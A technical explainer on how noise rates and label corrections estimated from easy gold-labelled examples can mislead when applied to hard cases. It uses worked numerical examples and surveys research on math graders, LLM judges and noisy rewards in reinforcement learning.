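# Using noise estimates and relabeling models fitted on easy gold examples to correct labels on hard examples

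## Weak labels, gold labels, and what makes a case hard

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labeled examples, but the cheapest labels include mistakes. A common remedy is to combine many cheap labels with a small set of trusted ones. A *weak supervisor*, which may be a person, a model or an automatic checker, labels many cases and is sometimes wrong. Someone with more time or skill checks a few hundred of the same cases and gives them *gold labels*, which are treated as correct. The checked cases form the *gold set*, and the rest, which have only *weak labels*, form the *pool*. Comparing the two kinds of label on the gold set shows how the weak supervisor errs, which can help correct or discount the weak labels in the pool.

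In AI safety, the term "weak supervisor" is associated with the work of Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they argued that people will only be able to supervise superhuman models weakly, because the models' behavior will be too complex to evaluate reliably. They studied this problem by analogy, using weaker models in place of people and training strong models on the weaker models' labels.

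Suppose a language model has written 10,000 solutions to math problems, and a cheaper model, the grader, has marked each one right or wrong. An expert checks 400 of them, mostly for short problems with numerical answers, because each takes her a couple of minutes. She finds that 240 are correct, 12 of which the grader had rejected, and 160 are incorrect, 16 of which the grader had accepted. These numbers are invented, but the arrangement is fairly common. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) scored a model on 300 textbook proof problems by sampling 16 solutions per problem and having a language model review each solution eight times. They accepted a solution only if no review found a substantive error. Scoring one model this way took 4,800 solutions and 38,400 reviews.

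The simplest estimate from the expert's 400 checks is the *noise rate*, the share of weak labels that are wrong. The grader erred on 28 cases, or 7 percent. Splitting by true class gives a false-negative rate of 5 percent (12 of 240) and a false-positive rate of 10 percent (16 of 160). These two rates determine the *transition matrix*, a table of the probability of each weak label for each true class. If the overall 7 percent rate holds for the 9,600 unchecked solutions, about 670 of them are marked incorrectly, but we can't tell which ones from the rate alone.

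A *relabeling model* is meant to find them. It is trained on the gold labels, takes a solution as input (often with the grader's mark), and outputs a new mark that replaces or revises the old one. *Example weights* leave the marks unchanged but adjust how much each case counts when a further model is trained on the pool. For example, a solution with a doubtful mark might count one fifth as much as a solution with a dependable one. One way to fit the weights is to adjust them until a model trained on the weighted pool does well on the 400 checked cases.

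The noise rate, relabeling model and weights are all based on 400 cases and applied to 9,600 others. We could use ordinary sampling theory to judge how far to trust the results if the 400 were a random sample of all 10,000, but often the sample isn't random.

### Why gold labels gather on easy cases

How hard a case is to label depends largely on whether a program can check it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes problems with a final answer, which a program can compare with a known one by string matching or symbolic algebra, from proofs, where a person has to examine every step. The paper's annotators, most of them with advanced graduate training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours, including rounds of review, on 200 model-written solutions to competition problems. At two and a half hours each, the 10,000 solutions in the example would take 25,000 hours, more than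 twelve working years for one person.

Even less exacting annotation is expensive. Annotation for *MathDebugger* (2025), a study of errors in synthetic math data, took 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers two months and cost about $50,000. When the budget runs short, the hard cases are the natural ones to drop. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) reports human solution times for search and coding tasks, with at least three people timed on each. For "Hard" coding problems, the researchers instead used published estimates, citing annotation cost, and spot-checked them on eight tasks.

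Which cases get gold labels also depends on what the checkers can handle. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems, four mathematics PhD students each received about 1,000 candidates and were told to choose those they felt familiar enough with to review. The percentages in the paper imply roughly 140 reviews in all. The chosen problems were familiar to the reviewers, but not necessarily easy. Expert labels can also be wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that PhD holders and PhD students err on as many as 40 percent of sufficiently specialized physics problems.

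Quality control can also skew a gold set toward easy cases. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics mark the first wrong step in model-written solutions. Three experts checked each solution, followed by a fourth and fifth if needed, until three agreed. The researchers discarded the solutions that never reached agreement, about 30 percent. Among the remaining flawed solutions, the first three experts had all agreed on 66.7 percent of those to grade-school problems and 47.8 percent of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set. The discarded solutions therefore probably came disproportionately from harder problems, so a rule meant to ensure clean labels probably also made the set easier.

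Gold sets tend to contain mostly easy cases unless someone plans and pays for a different mix. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose harder cases for *AdvancedMathBench*. They removed proofs that an automatic verifier judged the same way every time and sent PhD-level experts the plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. The project behind *OPV* (2025), a verifier for long chains of reasoning, likewise spent 80 percent of each round's expert labeling on the solutions with the least consistent verdicts.

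### Hard for people, hard for models, hard to verify

So far "easy" has meant "quick for the expert to check", but it can mean other things. Hase and colleagues list several things people might mean when they call a problem hard. They might mean that only specialists can solve it, that it takes a long time, or that people are unsure of their answers. They might also mean that equally expert people disagree about the answer while agreeing that there is one, or that a reliable method exists but is expensive, such as a laboratory experiment.

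*Difficulty for people* is a measure such as grade level, an expert's rating, the time a competent person needs, or the share of test-takers who fail. Researchers also use cruder proxies, such as the number of reasoning steps or the length of the question or answer.

*Difficulty for models* comes from the models' own results. One version uses loss, the penalty a model incurs for giving the right label a low probability. Hase and colleagues train models of identical architecture on growing amounts of data and average the probability they give to an item's correct label; a low average marks a hard item. The other main version is item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, and sets

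P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The chance is 88 percent if the model's ability is two units above the difficulty, and 12 percent if it is two units below. Nobody observes θ or β directly, so the fitting procedure estimates them by finding the values that best fit a table of which models solved which items. If every model has attempted every item, ranking the items by estimated difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by how many models failed each one.

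In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to results from a public leaderboard, covering six benchmarks with between 4,354 and 5,870 models each. They then sorted each benchmark's items by difficulty into ten equal bins. Refitting on a random quarter of the models left the ordering almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.998, and newer models not used in the fit also did worse in the harder bins. But β measures an item's difficulty relative to a population of models, and a stronger population could reorder the items. An item with a wrong answer key also gets a high β.

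*Difficulty of verification* is the effort someone needs, or the error they risk, in deciding whether a given solution is right. It can be low even when solving is very hard. Finding the factors of a very large number may be out of reach, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Difficulty of verification also depends on whether the label is meant to cover only the final answer or the reasoning too. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues' experts found a faulty step in 3.5 percent of those to grade-school problems and in 51.8 percent of those to Omni-MATH problems. A program can easily check the final answers in both sets, but in the Omni-MATH set it would accept many solutions whose reasoning a mathematician would reject.

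In models, too, being better at solving problems doesn't guarantee being better at checking solutions. On Kong and colleagues' undergraduate proof problems, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 53.0. But when they judged other models' proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9 percent of the invalid ones and GPT-5.2 rejected 65.0 percent. These proofs were selected for being confusing, so the percentages would probably be higher on ordinary proofs.

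Human and model difficulty can differ sharply. Kordi and colleagues reproduce a question that asks what happens to a ball rolling along the ground when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The question has a third-grade rating in the benchmark, but models' results put it in the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A question about a specialized method of depositing thin films has a postgraduate rating but is in the easiest bin.

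### How well human and model difficulty agree

Such clashes matter because they are common. Kordi and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Most of the human measures had correlations with β between −0.3 and 0.3, and school level and expert ratings correlated no more strongly than the rest.

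Some of that weakness comes from the measures. Answer length is a poor measure of difficulty. The items from MATH, a set of competition problems, all come from its hardest level, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to lower a correlation. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid the first problem by using exam questions whose difficulty comes from field tests on real students. They fitted the Rasch model to 21 language models and still found weak agreement. The best evidence for agreement comes from contest mathematics, where *RIDE* (2025) compares a problem-solving community's difficulty ratings with models' average accuracy.

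| Items | Human measure | Rank correlation with difficulty for models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | student field tests | 0.13 | Li and colleagues |
| Two reading tests | student field tests | about 0.3 on each | Li and colleagues |
| SAT math | student field tests | 0.39 | Li and colleagues |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | reasoning steps | 0.49 | Kordi and colleagues |
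| MATH, hardest level | reasoning steps | −0.08 | Kordi and colleagues |
| MATH, hardest level | answer length | 0.56 | Kordi and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | answer length | −0.28 | Kordi and colleagues |
| Contest problems | community rating | 0.52 (sign reversed, since the source correlates with accuracy) | *RIDE* |

The medical figure should be read with caution because at least 90 percent of the models solved about three quarters of those questions, which leaves little variation for any human measure to track. The disagreement between people and models in Li and colleagues' data also runs mostly one way. More than 90 percent of the models solved 70.4 percent of the medical questions in the hardest third for students. The reverse was rare, since a majority of the models failed at most 1.3 percent of the items in the easiest third for people across the four exams. The rolling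 ball looks like an exception, at least on exams like these. If so, a gold set that is easy for people will be mostly easy for capable models too, and a pool that is hard for people will include many cases these models handle easily.

Human difficulty is still useful despite this weak agreement. Hase and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B was less accurate on harder test items by every measure of difficulty they tried, although the measures correlated poorly with one another. The two findings are compatible because average accuracy over a few hundred hard items can be clearly lower even when the ranking of individual items is imprecise. Models' internal activations also contain information about human difficulty that their scores do not show. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear predictors on these activations. The best predictor recovered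 difficulty derived from human success rates on contest problems with a rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.58 for difficulty derived from model success rates on GSM8K. The two figures come from different problem sets, which may explain part of the gap.

For correcting labels, the most important kind of difficulty is the fourth, difficulty for the weak supervisor itself, meaning the probability that its label on a given case is wrong. The expert in the example instead selected solutions by how quickly she could verify them. Suppose the grader errs on 5 percent of the solutions that are easy for it and 25 percent of those that are hard for it, and that half of the 10,000 are easy for it, so that 15 percent of all its marks are wrong. If the solutions she can check quickly are mostly easy for the grader too, her gold set might be 90 percent grader-easy, and she would measure the 7 percent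 given earlier, less than half the true rate. If her choice is unrelated to the grader's weaknesses, she would measure about 15 percent, the correct rate. If her quick checks are contest problems with whole-number answers, which she can look up while the grader struggles with the reasoning, 80 percent of her set might be grader-hard. She would then measure 21 percent and overestimate the noise, even though she could fairly call her gold set easy.

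## What a noise estimate assumes when it is carried to hard cases

The overall noise rate is not enough to correct labels, because false positives and false negatives push the results in opposite directions. Correction methods keep the two apart in the transition matrix. The expert's 400 checks give this one:

| True class | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.90 |

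Each row adds up to 1. The matrix has no entry for difficulty, so anyone who applies it to the 9,600 unchecked solutions assumes that the grader makes mistakes there at the same two rates.

### Gold Loss Correction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced a method called Gold Loss Correction, which estimates the matrix from gold labels and then trains on the whole pool. Their gold cases have no weak labels, so they can't count disagreements as the expert does. The method has three steps:

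1. Train a network on the pool to predict the probability of each weak label from the case itself.
2. Run that network on the gold cases of one true class and average its predictions. The averages form that class's row of the matrix. If the network gives three right solutions acceptance probabilities of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.96, the row is 0.95 and 0.05.
3. Train a second network to predict the true class. For a gold case, compare its prediction with the gold label. For a pool case, first multiply the prediction by the matrix, which turns it into a prediction of the weak label, and compare that with the weak label.

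Suppose the second network gives a solution an 80 percent chance of being right. With the expert's matrix, the grader should accept it with probability 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78. Training then compares this prediction with the grader's actual mark. A rejection counts for less than it would without the matrix, because the matrix accounts for the grader rejecting some right solutions.

The method worked well in its original tests. Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted the labels of image and text datasets at eleven strengths, from none to complete, and kept gold labels for 5, 10 or 25 percent of the cases. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average error across these settings was 6.9 percent with the correction, 42.6 percent without it, and 29.4 percent for a network trained only on the gold labels. When the task was to label the words in tweets by part of speech,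 the average errors were 18.4, 41.5 and 25.3 percent, in the same order.

The design of these tests ensured that two assumptions held. The first is that gold cases and pool cases come from the same distribution, which held because the researchers picked the gold cases at random. The second is that the weak label depends on the case only through its true class. This held because the researchers drew the wrong labels from a fixed matrix, regardless of how difficult each case was. The third step relies on this second assumption when it applies the same matrix to every pool case. The averaging step needs a slightly different condition, that once the case is known, its true class gives no further information about its weak label. This condition holds whenever the content of a case determines its class.

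The average rates are still right if only one of these assumptions fails. If the gold set is too easy but the grader errs equally often on all cases, the rates measured on easy cases also hold for hard ones. If the grader errs more on hard cases but the gold set is a random sample, the matrix is right for the pool as a whole, though it overstates the noise on easy cases and understates it on hard ones. If both assumptions fail, the average is wrong too, as when the expert's mostly easy gold set showed 7 percent noise instead of 15.

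There are good reasons to doubt the second assumption. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call it an approximation that is useful when, for instance, non-experts confuse two dog breeds regardless of the particular dog. A survey, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), describes a statistical test on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing images with real labeling errors, that rejected the hypothesis that the noise was independent of the image. For graders of mathematical solutions, error rates measured by difficulty are better evidence, and the next section covers them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training directly on the gold labels helps their method account for some of the noise that varies from case to case, but most of the gain in their experiments seemed to come from the matrix.

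### Forward and backward correction

Multiplying the network's prediction by the matrix, as in the third step, is called *forward correction*. Patrini and colleagues proved that if the matrix is correct, there is enough data and the network is flexible enough, the network that best fits the weak labels after forward correction also best fits the true labels.

They also studied *backward correction*, which leaves the prediction alone and changes the loss. It multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. With the expert's matrix, the loss for an accepted solution becomes

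1.06 × (loss if the label were "right") − 0.06 × (loss if the label were "wrong"),

and the loss for a rejected solution becomes

1.12 × (loss if the label were "wrong") − 0.12 × (loss if the label were "right").

For a correct solution, the grader produces the first loss 95 percent of the time and the second 5 percent of the time. The "wrong" terms cancel on average, leaving exactly the loss for a correct label. This guarantee is stronger than forward correction's because it applies to the average loss of every network, including those that fit badly. In practice, the inverse can have large entries, which make the loss unstable. Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction did better in their experiments, and that estimating the matrix was the main obstacle to near-perfect results.

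An average is also less reassuring for a case that occurs once. According to *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), loss correction fails with substantial probability on rare cases in the data. Even with the true noise rates, it can fail when the supervisor's errors follow a pattern. The later discussion of systematic errors covers this problem.

With two classes, the size of the entries in the inverse depends on one number:

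J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

J is the determinant of the matrix, and inverting the matrix requires dividing by it. It equals the rate at which the grader accepts correct solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For the expert's matrix, J is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that tosses a coin.

J links the share of solutions the grader accepts to the share that are right:

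share accepted = false-positive rate + J × share right.

Solving for the share right gives the corrected estimate:

share right = (share accepted − false-positive rate) / J.

### Easy rates applied to hard solutions

This example uses new, invented error rates. A grader mislabels 5 percent of easy solutions and 35 percent of hard ones, and these rates are the same for right and wrong solutions, so J is 0.90 on easy solutions and 0.30 on hard ones. Of 1,000 hard solutions, 300 are right. The grader accepts 65 percent of the right ones (195) and 35 percent of the 700 wrong ones (245), or 440 in all.

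The grader accepted 44 percent of the hard solutions. Someone with gold labels only for easy solutions would use the easy rates and estimate that (0.44 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 43 percent are right. The hard rates give the correct answer, (0.44 − 0.35) / 0.30 = 30 percent. The easy rates lower the raw figure only from 44 to 43 percent, although 350 of the 1,000 marks are wrong.

The picture is worse for individual solutions:

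| Among 1,000 hard solutions | Implied by the easy rates | True number |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 412 | 195 |
| Accepted but wrong | 28 | 245 |
| Rejected but right | 22 | 105 |
| Rejected and wrong | 538 | 455 |

An accepted hard solution looks 94 percent likely to be right (412 of 440), but the true figure is 44 percent (195 of 440). Anyone who builds a training set from the accepted solutions would therefore expect about one in sixteen to be wrong, when more than half are wrong.

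How much this hurts a model trained with forward correction depends on the kind of error. Suppose the model can learn to tell right hard solutions from wrong ones. The grader accepts the right ones 65 percent of the time, and the model fits that rate with the easy matrix by giving them a 67 percent chance of being right, since 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.65. It similarly gives the wrong ones a 33 percent chance. Both estimates are far too close to 50 percent, but a cutoff at 50 percent still sorts every solution correctly. Patrini and colleagues cite similar but more general results, which show that a flexible model with enough data can tolerate a great deal of noise that doesn't favor one class.

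Lopsided errors are more damaging. Suppose the grader still accepts 95 percent of right hard solutions but also accepts 60 percent of wrong ones, so J is 0.35, slightly better than before. With the easy matrix, the model assigns wrong hard solutions a (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 61 percent chance of being right, and a 50 percent cutoff accepts all of them. With the correct hard matrix, that chance would be zero.

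### When J is negative

J falls below zero when the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to more than 1, which means the grader accepts a larger share of wrong solutions than of right ones. This could happen with hard proofs if the grader rewards familiar wording, since a confident wrong proof may use it and an unusual correct proof may not. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite false-positive rates between 35 and 66.8 percent for language-model judges on answers that open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. For J to be negative, those judges would also have to reject many right answers.

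Suppose the grader accepts 45 percent of correct hard solutions and 60 percent of incorrect ones, so that J is −0.15. If 30 percent of the solutions are correct, the grader accepts 55.5 percent of them. If the model writing the solutions improves until 50 percent are correct, the grader accepts only 52.5 percent. After correction with the easy rates, the estimated share of correct solutions falls from 56 to 53 percent while the true share rises by 20 points, so the evaluation would rank the better model below the worse one.

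Training goes wrong in the same way. Using the easy rates treats the marks as evidence for the opposite of what they indicate, so collecting more marks makes the trained model more certain of the wrong answer. The true rates would fix this, because dividing by a negative J reverses the direction. In the example, the true rates give the correct 30 percent, since (0.555 − 0.60) / −0.15 = 0.30. But a J measured on easy solutions is positive, so it does not show that the direction needs reversing.

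A random gold sample can also hide the problem. If four fifths of the right solutions and four fifths of the wrong ones are easy, with a J of 0.90, and the rest are hard, with a J of −0.15, the overall J is 0.69. The reversal would show up only if the rates were computed separately for the hard solutions.

### Anchor points

Some methods estimate the matrix without gold labels by using *anchor points*, which *Part-dependent Label Noise* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines as cases that belong to a particular class with probability one. If a solution is certainly right, the probability that the grader accepts it is the first entry of the matrix. A network trained on the weak labels estimates that probability, so its outputs on anchor points are estimates of the noise rates.

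The anchor points are not known in advance, so Patrini and colleagues look for them among the cases to which the network gives a high probability of the class in question. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the usual rule as taking the case at the 97th percentile of that probability, or the case with the highest probability when there are a hundred classes.

Such a rule favors easy cases. In the worked example, a network that has learned to predict the grader's verdicts gives easy right solutions an acceptance probability of about 95 percent and hard right solutions about 65 percent. The cases near the top of that ranking are easy, so the method estimates a false-negative rate of 5 percent and applies it to every case. Neither paper describes anchor points as easy cases, but a method that selects the weak supervisor's most predictable labels will tend to select correct ones. This problem remains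 even when most of the pool is hard, as long as a few percent of the cases are easy.

Xia and colleagues point out that when noise varies from case to case, an anchor point gives only one row of the matrix, and only for that case. They also note that weak labels alone can't determine a separate matrix for every case, because different combinations of true labels and noise would produce the same weak labels. For example, if the grader accepts half of a group of similar hard proofs, it could be that half are right and the grader makes no mistakes, or that all are right and the grader wrongly rejects half.

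Further assumptions can help extend a noise estimate to hard cases. Xia and colleagues assume that noise depends on the parts of a case, such as regions of an image, and build each case's noise matrix by combining matrices for its parts. *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction* (Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand, 2026) reduces the problem to a single noise value per case, and other researchers train networks to predict the whole matrix. All of these methods need some information about how the supervisor behaves on hard cases, but anchor points mostly provide information about easy ones.

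### The same formula in judge evaluation

Researchers who use a language model as a judge face the same problem when they want to know what share of another model's answers are correct. They call their gold set the calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for imperfect tests. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of incorrect answers it rejects:

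share correct = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is 1 minus the false-negative rate and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, so this is the formula from the worked example, with J as the denominator. Lee and colleagues require J to be positive.

They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. The researchers estimated its error rates on a random tenth of the pairs and used them to correct its verdicts on the rest. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of the splits. Because the splits were random, the pairs used to estimate the error rates were no easier than the others.

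Lee and colleagues also say that their estimate stays unbiased when the calibration set and the test set come from different distributions, provided the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. Only the share of correct answers may change. The claim therefore supports calibrating on easy answers only if the judge's error rates are the same on the hard ones. In the simulation that supports the claim, they held those error rates fixed and varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25 to 75 percent.

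The narrow claim is still useful. Suppose 60 percent of the easy solutions and 30 percent of the hard ones are right, and the grader mislabels 5 percent of right and wrong solutions in both groups. It accepts 32 percent of the hard solutions, and the formula returns (0.32 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 30 percent, the true figure. A common alternative, the difference estimator used in prediction-powered inference, adds the average gap between gold and weak labels in the calibration set to the share accepted. Here the gap is 1 point, so it returns 33 percent. But if the grader's error rate on hard solutions is 35 percent and the formula still uses 5 percent, it returns 43 percent, as before.

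Lee and colleagues give a reason to expect such a change when they observe that the same judge can have higher sensitivity and specificity on easier tasks. Their appendix discusses a weaker condition, in which the judge's error rates may depend on additional features of an answer as long as that dependence is the same in both sets. Difficulty could be one of these features, but that would require calibration answers at each level of difficulty.

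Wrong error rates also give a false impression of precision. Suppose there are 1,000 hard solutions and 400 gold labels, half on right solutions and half on wrong ones. If the gold labels are on easy solutions, the estimate is 43 percent, plus or minus 4 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula without its small-sample adjustments. The true value, 30 percent, is well outside that interval. If the gold labels are on hard solutions, the estimate is centered on 30 percent but uncertain by about 20 points either way, because the formula divides by a much smaller J.

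### Corrected rewards in reinforcement learning

The best recent results for noise correction come from experiments that measured the rates on the training data itself. They concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem, an automatic verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In the terms used here the verifier is the weak supervisor. If its errors depend only on whether a solution is right, they shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong solutions by the factor J. Backward correction undoes this by replacing each reward with

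(reward − false-positive rate) / J.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, with errors added to the rewards at known rates. With a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent, correction raised the final accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 69.4 to 71.2 percent. At rates of 40 and 50 percent, where J is only 0.1, it raised accuracy from 48.4 to 56.3 percent, far below the 74.3 percent reached with clean rewards.

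They then used real reward models, which are trained to score solutions, as verifiers. They set aside a fifth of the training problems, altered numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted how often each reward model was wrong. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 39 percent of the right ones. A code reward model accepted 53 percent of wrong programs and rejected 23 percent of right ones, so its J was 0.24. Correction helped in every pairing of model and reward model, by 2.3 to 6.7 points in math but by only 0.1 and 1.5 points in code.

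Cai and colleagues instead estimated the false-negative rate during training. Their verifier compared final answers by rule and sometimes rejected right answers in an unexpected format. They had a small language model, TinyV, recheck a random tenth of the rejected solutions to keep a running estimate of the share of right answers that the rules missed. They used this estimate in a forward correction for reinforcement learning, which doesn't require estimating the false-positive rate. With a false-negative rate of 20 percent, an accepted solution gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one −0.8. These weights average zero for right solutions and −J for wrong ones, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the model learns by moving away from wrong solutions.

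| Trained model | Verifier | Accuracy without correction (%) | Accuracy with correction (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5 | 59.2 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B reward model | 64.0 | 68.5 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9 | 73.2 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B reward model | 72.6 | 74.9 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
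| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | rules | 31.6 | 33.7 | Cai and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | rules | 50.8 | 53.2 | Cai and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | rules | 15.9 | 17.3 | Cai and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | rules | 41.1 | 43.1 | Cai and colleagues |

The first four rows show accuracy on GSM8K, and the last four show average accuracy over six harder math benchmarks. The gains on the harder benchmarks were less consistent when Cai and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. By that measure, correction helped two of the four models and slightly hurt the other two.

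These gains are only indirect evidence that the estimated rates were accurate. In the runs shown in the table, El Mansouri and colleagues subtracted the average corrected reward for each problem, which removes the false-positive rate from the formula and leaves the ordinary noisy signal divided by J. With a single pair of rates for all problems, leaving the rewards alone and giving them more weight against the penalty for drifting away from the starting model would produce the same run. Cai and colleagues' corrected runs differ from their uncorrected ones in more than the noise estimate. The standard algorithm, GRPO, also divides by the spread of the rewards for each problem, which would cancel a backward correction completely, so they dropped that division in the corrected runs.

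With the rates from the worked example, the reward signal should be divided by 0.90 on easy problems and by 0.30 on hard ones. If a trainer divides by 0.90 throughout, hard problems get a third of the weight they should have, but training still pushes toward right solutions on average. Using easy rates would therefore do less damage in training than in estimating how many hard solutions are right, provided that J is positive on the hard problems. Both groups assume that it is. Cai and colleagues' code even replaces an estimated J at or below zero with a small positive number, so if J really were negative, training would keep pushing toward wrong solutions.

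Cai and colleagues also tested the effect of using wrong error rates. They injected errors with a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent, then ran the corrections with rates up to 10 percentage points too high or too low. Backward correction still did well when the rates were too low but got worse when they were too high. Forward correction barely changed. Rates estimated on easy cases will usually be too low for hard ones, so these results are evidence for using them when the gap is small. The 30-point gap in the worked example is well outside the range they tested.

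In another experiment, the verifier rejected 5 percent of correct solutions in some answer formats and 45 percent in others, with a false-positive rate of 20 percent in every format. The untrained model had an average accuracy of 20.3 percent. Training without correction lowered this to 17.6 percent, while training with backward correction raised it to 31.2 percent and with forward correction to 31.9 percent. Correction can evidently still work when the noise rate differs greatly between kinds of cases. But here the noise rate varied with answer format rather than difficulty, and J was positive for every format.

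El Mansouri and colleagues leave separate rates for each level of difficulty to future work, and their analysis suggests that estimating such rates would take many gold labels. The number their guarantee requires grows with 1/J². Estimating J to within a fifth of its value with 95 percent confidence takes about 270 gold labels of each class when J is 0.90, and about 2,430 when it is 0.30. The team also created its wrong answers only by altering numbers. A reward model may detect an altered number more easily than a mistake that a language model makes on its own. If so, the measured false-positive rate would be too low even for the grade-school problems it came from.

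## How weak supervisors' error rates change with difficulty

In the last section's example, the grader mislabeled 5 percent of easy solutions and 35 percent of hard ones, and these rates were the same for right and wrong solutions. Real graders' error rates rarely change so evenly. On harder problems, language-model graders usually reject more right answers, but they don't always accept more wrong ones. How many wrong answers they accept depends heavily on which model wrote the answers.

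### Right answers to hard problems

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems and then grade the solutions. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. About half of the problems were mathematical, from grade-school exercises to Olympiad questions, and the rest tested knowledge or verbal reasoning. Every problem had a known answer, but the graders didn't see it.

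Each of 15 models attempted each problem 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct attempts across all the models, so it reflects difficulty for models in general, not for people or any one grader. They sorted the problems into four equal groups, from hardest to easiest. For each problem, each grader judged eight solutions from each model, half right and half wrong where possible.

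In all three subject areas, the graders accepted more of the correct solutions as the problems got easier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives a false-negative rate of 49.0 percent for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent for the easiest. These two figures aren't in Zhou and colleagues' text and probably come from their chart of GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct solutions per difficulty group, in which case they describe one grader, not the average of 15. For that grader, a gold set drawn from the easiest quarter would understate the false-negative rate on the hardest quarter by a factor of about eighty.

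The main explanation is that graders tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are grading. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently colored balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags match again with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob can choose from have the color Alice moved. On average, the 15 models solved this problem in 7.5 percent of their attempts. GPT-4o, as the grader, got 1/5 and rejected a correct solution.

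Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check GPT-4o's reasoning for mistakes in its own solutions. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found such mistakes in 39.1 percent of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly rejected an answer.

Some of the other rejections may have been reasonable, because the researchers counted a solution as right if its final answer was right, while the grading instructions asked for any mistake in the response. Zheng and colleagues' experts found that solutions with correct final answers contain faulty steps far more often on Olympiad-level problems than on grade-school ones. Rejections of such solutions could account for part of the rise in false negatives.

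The trend also appeared in math with a much larger grader, Qwen3-235B, and with two other grading prompts. It held, too, when the researchers measured difficulty without using any gold answers. For this they drew eight answers to each problem from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and calculated

difficulty = entropy of the answers / log 8.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. The score is 0 if all eight agree, 1 if all eight differ, and 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers. Anyone with a pool of weakly labeled problems could sort it by this score before paying for gold labels.

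### Wrong answers from strong models

The rate at which the 15 graders accepted wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty. Error rates estimated from easy gold labels would therefore be about right for false positives but too low for false negatives. The correction would then err in the opposite direction from the last section's example. With a 30 percent false-positive rate at every level and the survey's two false-negative rates, correcting with the easy rates would give an estimate that 9 percent of solutions were right when 30 percent were.

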